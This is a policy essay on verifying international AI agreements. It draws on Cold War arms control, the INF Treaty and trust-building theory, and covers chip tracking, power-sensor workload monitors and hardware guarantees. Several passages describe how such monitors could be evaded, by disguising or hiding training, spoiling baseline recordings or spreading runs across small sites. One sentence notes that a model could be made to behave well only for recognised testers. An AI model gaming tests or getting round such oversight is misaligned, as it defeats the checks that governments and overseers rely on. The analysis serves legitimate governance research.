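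Coe and Vaynman assume that a deal always produces a surplus, because arming wastes money. In *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021), David Trachtenberg, the former Pentagon official who doubts that arms control with China can work, questions how much a deal saves. He points out that American arms control agreements did not reduce military spending, and that presidents often promised the Senate to pay in full for new nuclear weapons to win support for the agreements. There may still have been a surplus, since spending might have been higher without the agreements, and a lower risk of war is also a gain. But if the surplus, S, is small, a deal needs better monitoring than it would if S were large, and some deals are not worth making.

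### How much evidence is enough

In the model, both sides know τ, but in real negotiations officials argue about how good the monitoring is and how good it has to be. Allan Krass argues in his SIPRI study that technical analysis cannot settle how good it has to be. Seismologists can calculate the chance that a network of instruments will detect a nuclear test of a given size, but not whether a 30 per cent chance of exposure would deter a cheat or whether the other government should insist on 90 per cent. Daley (2026) makes the same point in *Proving the Negative* about the 1963 test-ban talks, where the inspection quotas that Washington and Moscow proposed were both political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

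Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, made the best-known case for imperfect monitoring when he asked the Senate to approve the second SALT treaty in 1979. He said that any Soviet cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to matter, and that the United States would detect anything larger in time to respond. One senator told Brown that his wife might be suspicious if he came home and said he had been "adequately faithful". Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative. Other Americans thought that even a trivial violation was a test of their resolve. The most suspicious assumed that the Soviets were hiding something. "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden," wrote the analyst Amrom Katz. Krass remarks that this is true by definition, so no evidence could ever count against it.

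Brown also knew that a militarily sensible standard could be impossible to defend in public. One proposal for a ban on making nuclear explosives would have accepted monitoring that could miss secret production each year equal to 1 per cent of the American stockpile, enough material for about 1,000 weapons. Brown thought a president who called this adequate would probably make the front page of the *New York Times*.

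For Coe and Vaynman, such quarrels result mostly from the trade-off. If inspections gave away no secrets, the two governments could adopt whatever level satisfied the most suspicious senator. This is a good answer to people who want extensive monitoring, but not to people like Katz, who would be unsure even if τ were 1 because they would not believe the figure.

Opponents of an agreement can also demand inspections for political reasons, expecting the other side to refuse. In 1984 Vice-President George Bush proposed a ban on chemical weapons under which inspectors could visit any government facility at short notice. Coe and Vaynman report that American intelligence agencies, military chiefs and diplomats had objected to offering terms that the United States could not itself accept. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) argues that supporters of arms control help such opponents when they assume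 that no terms acceptable to other states can win political support at home.

Distrust also affects the estimates. In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that states would need more inspection as their arsenals shrank, because a few hidden weapons would count for more. Coe and Vaynman make much the same argument when comparing a limit of a hundred weapons with a limit of zero. But Krass points out that arsenals grew for the next two decades, and Americans demanded more inspection, when by Wiesner's logic they should have demanded less. He thinks suspicion grew along with the weapons. In terms of the model, a government that distrusts its rival will put λ and G higher and τ lower than a less suspicious one would with the same intelligence. Monitoring can reduce the trust a deal requires, but how much monitoring a government asks for depends partly on how much it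 already distrusts the other side.

### Looking and showing

Monitoring can still be useful. In *Trust but Verify*, Abbott (1993) argues that states design arms treaties partly to produce information, because uncertainty about each other is one of their main problems. He distinguishes verification, in which each party investigates the other for itself, from assurance, in which each gathers and shares information about itself. Counting a rival's silos by satellite is verification, while giving the rival a list of one's own silos is assurance.

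A complying state has its own reasons to offer assurance, since a rival may otherwise assume the worst, as Soviet officials did about American germ weapons. Offering assurance is also safer than admitting inspectors because the state chooses what to reveal, but a cheating state can do the same. Assurance therefore works best when combined with the rival's own checks. Late in the second round of SALT, the Soviets handed over official figures for their bombers and missile launchers, and their chief negotiator said he had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history". The United States could check many of these figures by satellite, so it did not have to take them all on trust, and it had already learned much of what they revealed from satellite images.

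Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. But the inspecting side would have to trust the third party to report any cheating, and the inspected side would have to trust it to keep everything else secret. After the CIA had used the UN teams in Iraq, a government in Saddam's position would have had little reason to trust one. Much of the appeal of automatic checks on chips and data centres is that they would require less trust if they could report only whether a state had complied.

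## Whether promises about AI can be checked

Promises about AI are harder to check than promises about missile silos. A silo has only one use, so a government can learn most of what it needs to know by counting silos from a satellite. The same rack of AI chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and it looks the same from outside. To check a rival's promise about AI, a government therefore has to learn something about what the rival's chips are computing, which is usually kept very secret.

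### Four promises, from most to least checkable

Suppose the United States and China were considering four promises: to keep training runs below a certain size, to release a model only after it passes agreed safety tests, to prevent certain uses of deployed models, and to require human approval for every military strike. The table ranks these promises by how well a rival could check them.

| Promise | What a checker would have to see | Reason for its rank |
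|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of training runs | How many advanced chips exist and roughly what they did for months | A large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power |
| Release only models that passed tests | The right model, on a computer that neither side can tamper with | One building is enough for the test, but a model may behave differently afterwards |
| Prevent certain uses | Every copy of the model and what people ask it to do | A few servers can run a copy, and users expect privacy |
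| Keep humans in charge of strikes | Weapons software and officers' decisions in wartime | Weapons move, and their software can change in minutes |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" at the time and "limited" after the same five years. Their ratings treat data-centre computing as one category, but how easily a rule within it can be verified depends on how much computing it takes to break that rule.

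Confirming that one model passed a test is easier than proving that no forbidden training run took place anywhere. But a promise about tests usually covers every powerful model, including any that a country keeps to itself, so a checker first needs a good idea of what large training runs have taken place. Promises about how models are used are harder to check because running a model takes much less computing than training it. A government also cannot always catch misuse by its effects, because states often cannot find out who is behind a cyberattack, as Harack and colleagues note.

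The AI incident channel depends on a different kind of promise, that states will report accidents. To check that promise, a government would have to find out about an accident its rival had hidden. Harack and colleagues think states could not yet verify a shared system for detecting AI emergencies, but might be able to after five years. They note that the Soviet Union tried to hide the Chernobyl meltdown.

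### Checking a declared data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts to divide the checker's job into four questions. Did the declared work happen as the operator described it? Did it obey the rules? Did the same chips do anything else? Does the country have large groups of chips that it has not declared? A cheater would exploit whichever question the checkers answer worst, so they need to answer all four well.

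Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 5 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), and a country declares a data centre with 10,000 chips.

Inspectors would begin by counting the chips. The operator would give them a register of every chip, and they would compare a random sample of its serial numbers with those on the chips in the racks. Cameras and seals would then show whether anyone moved a chip between visits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this needs political access but no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot run continuously.

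Inspectors could then limit what the chips can do together. When many chips train one model, they constantly send each other corrections to it over very fast links. Answering a question in text requires them to exchange much less data. The operator could therefore divide the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods. The pods could still serve customers but could hardly train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective methods if governments need one soon, since inspectors never see the operator's code. Slow links would hamper services that handle images or video, and a training method that needed less communication could get around the limit.

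Sensors on the power supply offer another check, because training a model draws current in a different pattern from answering questions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Earlier researchers had taught software to recognise forbidden training from examples. Their software did well overall, but in one study it caught only 43 per cent of training under a disguise that was missing from its examples. Kimpson's software learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary work, usually within about three seconds.

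The weak point was the recording of permitted work, because an operator could secretly train a model while the inspectors were making the recording. In Kimpson's test, mixing 18 stretches of training, a minute and a half in all, with 340 stretches of permitted work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, and no alarm warned the inspectors. Kimpson also used a tiny model and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the monitor.

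False alarms would also be a problem at full scale. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips triggering alarms at the same time, as chips in a real training run should.

The inspectors can next add up the chip-hours, which come to 21.6 million for 10,000 chips over 90 days. If they can account for 95 per cent of these, about 1.1 million are left unexplained, too few for a forbidden training run. But five such data centres would together have 5.4 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for a forbidden run if the country could spread it across all five.

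To account for the hours, the inspectors have to confirm what the chips computed. The operator does not want to show them the model or its data, so a device on the data centre's network would record a cryptographic commitment to the data that passes through, a short string of characters that fits only that data but does not reveal it. Later the operator would load the full data into a separate cluster of computers. The cluster would check that the data fit the earlier commitments, rerun a few random pieces of the work and compare the results. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and guard these computers, while the operator's side controls the room around them and everything that leaves it. The inspectors would learn only whether the declaration was true.

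Each part of this procedure has gaps. A cheat might prepare data that give the right results without the declared work having been done. Chips of the same type can produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so the comparison has to allow some error. Both sides must also trust the recording device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides must trust, but this method cannot help with undeclared data centres.

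Once the inspectors know which model the chips produced, the same separate cluster can run safety tests on it. The testers keep their questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to pass. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's share. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state and that the science of testing is still young, so even a secure test could be a poor measure of a model's safety.

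The table shows how ready these methods are. The estimate for counting chips comes from Scher and Thiergart, and those for sensors and for re-running work come from Harack and colleagues.

| Method | What exists | What needs research | Time needed | Secret at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Registers, cameras and seals | Finding chips already sold | Under a year | Where data centres are and how operators guard them |
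| Slow links between pods | Ordinary network equipment | Limits that survive new training methods | No firm estimate, but little to invent | Very little |
| Power sensors | Tests on single chips | Recordings that a cheat cannot spoil | Perhaps several months to build devices | When the chips are busy, and with what kind of work |
| Re-running work | Methods for parts of the procedure | A cluster both sides trust, and ways to spot faked work | A few years | The model, its code and its data |
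| Testing the model | Small trials | Better tests and more secure chips | Simple versions soon | The model and the testers' questions |

The methods that reveal the least secret information also provide the weakest evidence. Counting chips and keeping the links between them slow can establish only what the chips could have done. Inspectors can check what the chips did by re-running the work, but a security failure would expose the operator's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the locations of nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive sites so that inspectors do not see those too.

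### Chips that report or enforce the rules

Hardware-enabled guarantees would build much of this checking into the equipment. In the design that Aarne and Petrie discuss, a small secure processor sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can send signed reports of what the chip has done, or enforce a rule by blocking forbidden work.

Each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest the two sides could design it together and justify every choice to each other. If they cannot work together, each could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Neither side could then exploit a flaw it had hidden without the other's help.

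Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Suppose they take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a cheat has tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

With 5,000 altered devices the chance is above 99 per cent, and with a single one it is 0.1 per cent.

These figures affect which agreements would survive the threat of a breakout. In Aarne and Petrie's model of the race, described earlier, a cheat is less likely to win if it is discovered quickly. Chips that attest would make discovery quick, and chips that enforce would also delay the cheat, who would have to find computing power elsewhere. Both should work well against a state that must train a new model to break out, since it would need thousands of altered or hidden chips. They would do little against a state that already has a dangerous model and only needs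 to get a copy out. Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device may be enough for that. An agreement not to train such models should therefore be more stable than one that allows training them but restricts their use.

The technology is not ready yet. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a processor that works beside existing chips, and about another year to make and install enough of them. Building the same functions securely into AI chips might take three to five years. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

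Inspectors may not be able to rely on the security features in today's chips. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student used a laptop to break an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Intel counted 55 weaknesses that became known in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. If inspectors relied on a chip and then found a flaw in its design, the owner might have to replace it. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

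### Civilian uses, hidden sites and cheaper training

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two features of a technology can make arms control very difficult. Its military and civilian uses may look alike, so inspectors have to see a great deal to catch a violation. It may also be used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspections expose other secrets. Agreements are least likely when a technology has both features.

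Promises to limit military AI seem hard to check because military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart and can share facilities. An army can use the same chips as a bank, and sometimes the same model. A data centre that trains a military system may also hold the data of many companies, which an inspection could expose. Limiting all large training runs would avoid part of the difficulty, because inspectors wouldn't have to decide which runs are military. But it would also hold back valuable civilian models, which makes governments less willing to accept it.

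Even perfect checks at declared sites would miss hidden ones. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance, and they think it would probably be too easy to build a secret data centre or hide AI chips among ordinary ones. Searchers might find a site with more than 50,000 chips. But as developers get better at spreading one training run over distant sites, a country could use many sites that are each too small to attract attention. Harack and colleagues deliberately make several pessimistic assumptions, including that this will work with little loss of efficiency.

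*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows how extensive a search for secret data centres might have to be. Governments would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and study satellite images. They might also send inspectors to every aluminium smelter, because smelters, like large data centres, need a lot of electricity, and one could have been secretly converted.

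Training a model of a given ability also takes less computing over time. Suppose better methods halve the amount needed every year. A model that takes 50,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 in five years, too few for inspectors to find easily. For this reason, Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on ability can last. They think checks could cover the newest and most expensive models, giving governments time to understand what those models can do and prepare defences before others can build similar ones.

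A promise not to release a powerful model openly is one of the easiest to check, because everyone can see when a developer breaks it. But nobody can take the model back afterwards. Anyone with enough chips to run it can remove its safeguards in private, and inspecting the developer's data centres would not reveal this.

### A supply chain with few firms

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more hopeful. Each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. If computing for the largest models kept growing at its recent pace, a training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. A run that large would be very hard to hide. Belfield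 concedes that the argument weakens if developers find much more efficient methods or can spread training across many sites.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory for the same reason. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new one to a data centre and keep track of it until its owner destroys it. This is more promising than searching for secret buildings, but companies have already sold millions of chips that nobody has tracked centrally.

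The concentration of the chip supply chain may not last either. American export controls give China a strong reason to build its own. If a Chinese factory made chips for a secret state project, the chips would not appear in any foreign company's sales records, and only spies or inspectors inside the factory could find out about them.

Large AI projects also need many people, and some of them may talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying can reveal every kind of violation, including hidden sites, and governments could start using them quickly. The reliability of these methods is unclear, since a state can choose loyal staff and watch them closely. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

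The case that promises about AI can be checked is strongest for very large training runs on chips that inspectors have tracked from the factory. It is weak for older chips and will weaken further as training gets cheaper.

### Pilots in 2026

Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system, though at a very small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the engineering company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which uses network taps and re-runs computations on a single rack of H200 chips. Amodo also hosted the chip that Kimpson tested. Another company, Lucid Computing, has put checking equipment on racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results even when a method fails. Amodo sells this kind of engineering and has reason to sound optimistic, so the attackers' reports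 should be better evidence than Amodo's account.

Demand is growing as well. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which brings together Chinese and Western researchers, finds that some available methods are more mature than others. It also finds that arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and companies.

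*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising verification on exported chips first. For example, an auditor could direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. Such checks would help enforce export rules and show which methods might work in a later agreement. China might object to practice that serves American controls, but the problems auditors found would matter to both countries.

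None of these pilots involves one government inspecting another. Harack and colleagues count their five years from the start of a serious effort, and tests on a few racks fall well short of one. If Washington and Beijing agreed tomorrow to limit training runs, they could soon start counting chips in declared data centres, but they could not yet confirm what those chips had computed without exposing secrets.

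### A human decision to strike

A weapon that waits for an officer's approval and one that attacks by itself can look identical, and the difference may be a few lines of software. Inspectors who examined a drone would not know what software it carried the next day. They might examine command centres instead, but these would contain some of the army's most sensitive secrets, such as how it chooses targets and how quickly it can respond.

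An army could keep signed electronic records of every approval and show some of them to its rival later. The records would prove only that someone had pressed a button, not that the officer had time to think or any real chance to refuse. An army could also produce convincing records in peacetime and switch to automatic approval once a war began, when no inspector would be there. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a definition of human control, each would have to rely almost entirely on intelligence gathering to judge whether the other was complying.

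Some versions of the promise need little checking because a state would gain little by cheating. Neither the United States nor China has much reason to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, so the Lima statement can hold without inspectors. An unchecked promise is much less reliable for a ship's defensive weapons, because waiting for an officer uses up vital seconds.

### Showing results without inspectors

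Governments that cannot agree on inspections can still explain how they test models and publish what they find, so that each can learn about some of the other's safety work without entering its data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a limited exchange of this kind about new threats and tests for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Officials could hold this exchange within the US–China AI dialogue and leave less sensitive matters to unofficial "track-two" meetings.

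RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) advises more caution about discussing technical detail. Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods on their own eventually, but a lead of even a few months could be important if AI progress sped up. RAND sees less risk in discussing non-technical subjects, such as each country's framework for managing AI risks. These discussions would help each government understand what the other's developers are supposed to do, but would not show whether the developers do it.

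Published results are more useful when a rival can repeat them. American testers can do this with the many Chinese models that are free to download, but Chinese testers can at best use the leading American models as customers. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognise such testers and make the model behave well for them, and that customers never see a model that a company or government keeps for its own use.

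The United States therefore gains more from visibility than China does. American companies could narrow this gap by letting Chinese specialists test a closed model under the kind of confidential arrangement that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried. The company would keep its model secret and the testers their questions, but the testers would still have to trust the company's word that customers were using the same model.

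## Whether rivals need some trust, or can build it

Suppose the United States and China met all four conditions for cooperating without trust: talking had little downside for them, some of their interests overlapped, neither would gain by cheating, and each could catch the other in time. Many people would say they still needed some trust. Inspectors can always miss something, and officials will not spend months negotiating unless they think the other side is serious. One government also has to take the first risk, before any inspectors are in place to protect it.

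Specialists disagree about how far this applies to the AI incident channel. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing as saying that the channel "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust". He thinks they need only accept that they are vulnerable to the same dangers. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, said of the wider dialogue that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Both could be right, because Sun was talking about a warning line and Chen about harder subjects such as AI weapons.

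Sun's colleague Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a condition for cooperating at all. If so, when Americans offer inspections as a substitute for trust, Beijing may think they are asking for access they haven't earned. Xiao still favours limited cooperation on AI, whose purpose she describes as "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation".

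Inspectors also check only the promises of the side they inspect. In 2015 John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said the nuclear deal with Iran was "based exclusively on verification and proof". That was fair from Washington's point of view, since inspectors could check what Iran was doing. But Iran had to rely on future American presidents to keep sanctions lifted, and Donald Trump left the deal in May 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A penalty for leaving might have protected Iran, but Iran could not impose one that Trump feared.

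### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a good test of whether rivals need trust, because the Soviet Union accepted inspections that it had refused for decades. The treaty covered land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Soviet missiles of this kind threatened Western Europe. In 1983 the United States began to deploy missiles there that could hit Soviet targets within minutes, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms control talks.

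President Ronald Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Geneva in November 1985 and in Reykjavik in October 1986. At Reykjavik they nearly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not accept limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against missiles. Gorbachev had made such limits a condition of any deal on intermediate-range missiles.

Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987. In June the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and in July he offered to give up these missiles in Asia as well as Europe, including the shorter-range ones. He and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records from both sides, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet total included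 239 new SS-23 missiles, which Moscow said could fly only 400 kilometres and so fell outside the treaty's range.

Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and could visit listed sites at short notice for thirteen years. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made long-range missiles that the treaty allowed. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans therefore devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

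The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so neither side had a right to inspect the other's sites when the United States accused Russia in July 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and later said that the missile could not fly as far as 500 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania. In October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, complaining as well that the treaty did not bind China. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

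### Trust in Reagan or safer inspections

Wheeler, Baker and Considine argue in *Trust or verification?* (2016) that there would have been no INF Treaty if Gorbachev had not come to trust Reagan. They treat a leader's willingness to become vulnerable as evidence of trust, and they think Gorbachev took two risks. Reagan might have used Soviet concessions to weaken the Soviet Union. Or he might have meant well but been unable to deliver, since his party had just lost the Senate and the Iran-Contra scandal had damaged him. Gorbachev would then have had to face his own hardliners with nothing to show for his concessions. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev said that after Reykjavik Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in private as he had before.

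Coe and Vaynman say instead that both governments came to see inspections as less dangerous. In the early 1980s the Americans had demanded inspections of any site at any time, and Soviet leaders thought this was a way to study their weapons. From 1986 the Americans worked on narrower inspections. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that foreign inspectors might embarrass the armed forces but would hardly change the balance of power.

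If trust was decisive, we would expect that once Gorbachev's opinion of Reagan improved, he accepted inspections that he thought a hostile America could exploit. If protecting secrets was decisive, we would expect both governments to have accepted the inspections they thought harmless and refused the rest, however well their leaders got on.

The Americans behaved as Coe and Vaynman would expect. In March 1987 they again proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviets surprised them by agreeing, and the Americans then decided they could not accept their own proposal. The National Security Archive writes that the treaty's inspections were based on the March proposal, but the final text limited short-notice visits to listed sites, so Coe and Vaynman are more accurate on this point. Even at the friendly Washington summit, when the Soviet chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, offered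 to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber, the American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

The Soviet evidence is more mixed, but the timing fits poorly with Wheeler and colleagues' argument. Gorbachev first accepted on-site inspections in 1986, at a conference in Stockholm on military exercises in Europe. By then he had met Reagan only once, in Geneva, and Reagan had recently disappointed him by rejecting a plan for nuclear disarmament. Wheeler and colleagues leave open whether Gorbachev would have made this concession without the Geneva meeting.

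Much of the evidence that Gorbachev trusted the Americans comes from recollections written after the Cold War had ended well. In his memoirs, published nine years after his April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz, he called the meeting a milestone. At the meeting itself, he offered deeper inspections than Washington was ready for, but he also accused the American government of "very real extortion from its partner". He told the Politburo afterwards that the conversation had been "good but empty".

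The argument for the February concession did not depend on trusting Reagan. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev set it out in a memorandum the day before the Politburo met, and the National Security Archive notes that Gorbachev's own arguments followed the memorandum closely. Yakovlev wrote that the scandal had weakened Reagan and that the right wing was running his administration, so only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. Yakovlev also implied that the concessions would not affect Soviet security.

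A leader's view of his rival may affect how dangerous an inspection seems. The Soviet generals considered the same secrets as Gorbachev and reached the opposite conclusion about inspections. During the Stockholm talks, Akhromeyev repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator, who favoured inspections, of "state treason". A more suspicious leader might have listened to Akhromeyev. Wheeler and colleagues similarly dispute the theory that a failing economy forced Gorbachev to seek cooperation. They accept that Soviet poverty helped him win support at home, but argue that his rivals for the leadership in 1985 would probably have continued the confrontation in the same circumstances.

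This shows that it mattered who led the Soviet Union, but not that Gorbachev had to trust Reagan, because he might have seen little danger in the inspections whoever was president. On the evidence, safer inspections better explain why both sides accepted the terms they did. Trust is more useful for explaining why Gorbachev kept making concessions when he got so little in return. He hoped the concessions would lead to a treaty on long-range weapons in 1988, but the two countries did not sign one until July 1991.

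According to Wheeler and colleagues, Washington reassured him in the meantime by not exploiting his concessions. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, later described three rules the administration had followed. It would not try to undermine the Soviet regime, it would keep negotiating on arms despite disputes on other subjects, and it would not gloat when Moscow gave way. None of these rules required an American concession on weapons.

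Trust between the two leaders would not have been enough, because other people had to approve the treaty. Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, wrote two weeks before the signing that Gorbachev's reforms were only a "breathing space" before Soviet power began to grow again. Former president Richard Nixon and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, attacked the treaty for removing missiles while leaving the Soviet Union with a larger conventional army. But in a *Washington Post* poll after the summit, 65 per cent of Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably, a slightly higher share than for Reagan. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, but Wheeler and colleagues accept that neither leader could have won over the sceptics at home without strict inspections.

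### Gestures that a hostile state would not make

If some trust is useful, rivals might try to build it deliberately. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one state should begin alone. It would announce a small conciliatory step, invite but not require its rival to respond in kind, and carry out the step on schedule. It would take a few more steps even if the rival did nothing at first. If the rival responded, later steps would be larger. If the rival took advantage, the first state would retaliate just enough to undo the gain. It would keep its nuclear deterrent throughout, so no single step could be fatal.

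President John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The test-ban treaty followed within two months, although the American and Soviet governments had been negotiating for years and both had other reasons to want it. But when Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him, Reagan refused, and the Soviet Union began testing again in February 1987.

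Osgood did not fully explain why a suspicious rival should believe the gestures. Andrew Kydd's answer is the costly signal, an act that shows benign intentions because a hostile state would be unwilling to make the sacrifice it requires.

Suppose a state could scrap a group of missiles to win its rival's trust. A peaceful state would lose 2 by scrapping them and later gain 3 from cooperation, for a net gain of 1. A hostile state, which had planned to use the missiles for threats, would lose 5 and later gain 4 by betraying the rival's trust, for a net loss of 1, so it would keep them. A rival that sees the missiles scrapped can therefore infer that the state is peaceful. Kydd regards the INF Treaty as the first important Soviet signal of this kind, and the treaty's terms support his view, since the Soviet Union had to give up far more missiles than the United States.

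However, a deceiver can imitate small gestures. If scrapping a fifth of the missiles were enough to win the rival's trust, a hostile state would lose only 1 and still gain 4. It would make the gesture as readily as a peaceful state, so the rival would learn nothing from it. Repeating the gesture does not help much if the state loses almost nothing each time, because a patient deceiver will keep making it.

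The reply is that a state should take only a small risk in response to a small gesture. If the rival responds to each fifth of the missiles given up with an equally small step, a deceiver must give up all five parts, losing 5 in total, before it can gain 4. It would do better to refuse, or to cheat early, when there was little to gain. This works only if the deceiver's losses add up. A government that pauses an AI training run can restart it the next day, so a deceiver may lose hardly more from ten such pauses than from one. Destroying missiles is more convincing because rebuilding them takes years.

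A gesture can also be too large. A peaceful state that thinks its rival is probably hostile will not disarm first, because it expects to be exploited. Kydd argues that a step of the right size exists for any level of initial trust. His critics doubt that governments can judge the right size that precisely. A rival may not notice that a few missiles have been removed, since armed forces move and replace weapons all the time.

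### Reassurance through reform at home

Political scientists have recently extended Kydd's model to choices a government makes about its own people. Such choices can reveal what a government wants while giving a rival less opportunity to take advantage. The Soviet Union would be weaker if it scrapped missiles while Washington kept its own, but it would get most of the benefit of letting its newspapers criticise officials whatever Washington did.

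The extended model keeps Kydd's two types of state, peaceful and hostile, and has two rounds. In the first round each state makes a choice that may reveal its type, and in the second both decide whether to cooperate on something important, such as arms control. The new element is β, the share of the first-round payoff that does not depend on the rival. It is 0 for a choice like disarmament in the older models and 1 for a purely domestic one. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A state that the other cheats loses k, and a peaceful state that cheats a cooperative rival gets L. A peaceful state will make the reassuring choice even if it is almost certain that its rival is hostile when

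β > k / (1 + k − L)

In the main example, k is 0.9 and L is −0.1, so β has to exceed 0.45 for trust to start from almost nothing. Below that level, neither side will begin without some minimum of trust, which falls as β rises. Above it, the gesture can be as large as the state likes. One side can even go first knowing that the other will not respond until later.

The choice must also be evidence of the government's foreign policy aims, which a new speed limit, for example, would not be. In the model, a moderate link between a government's domestic and foreign aims is enough, and the reassuring policy does not have to be liberal. When Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a Communist agent. Washington withheld its support until he had cracked down on Communists and begun to reform the economy, then received him at the White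 House that November.

The other case is the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, let more people emigrate, and loosened controls on the press and the economy. Shultz wrote that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Reagan and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, also took the reforms as a sign that agreements with Moscow were possible.

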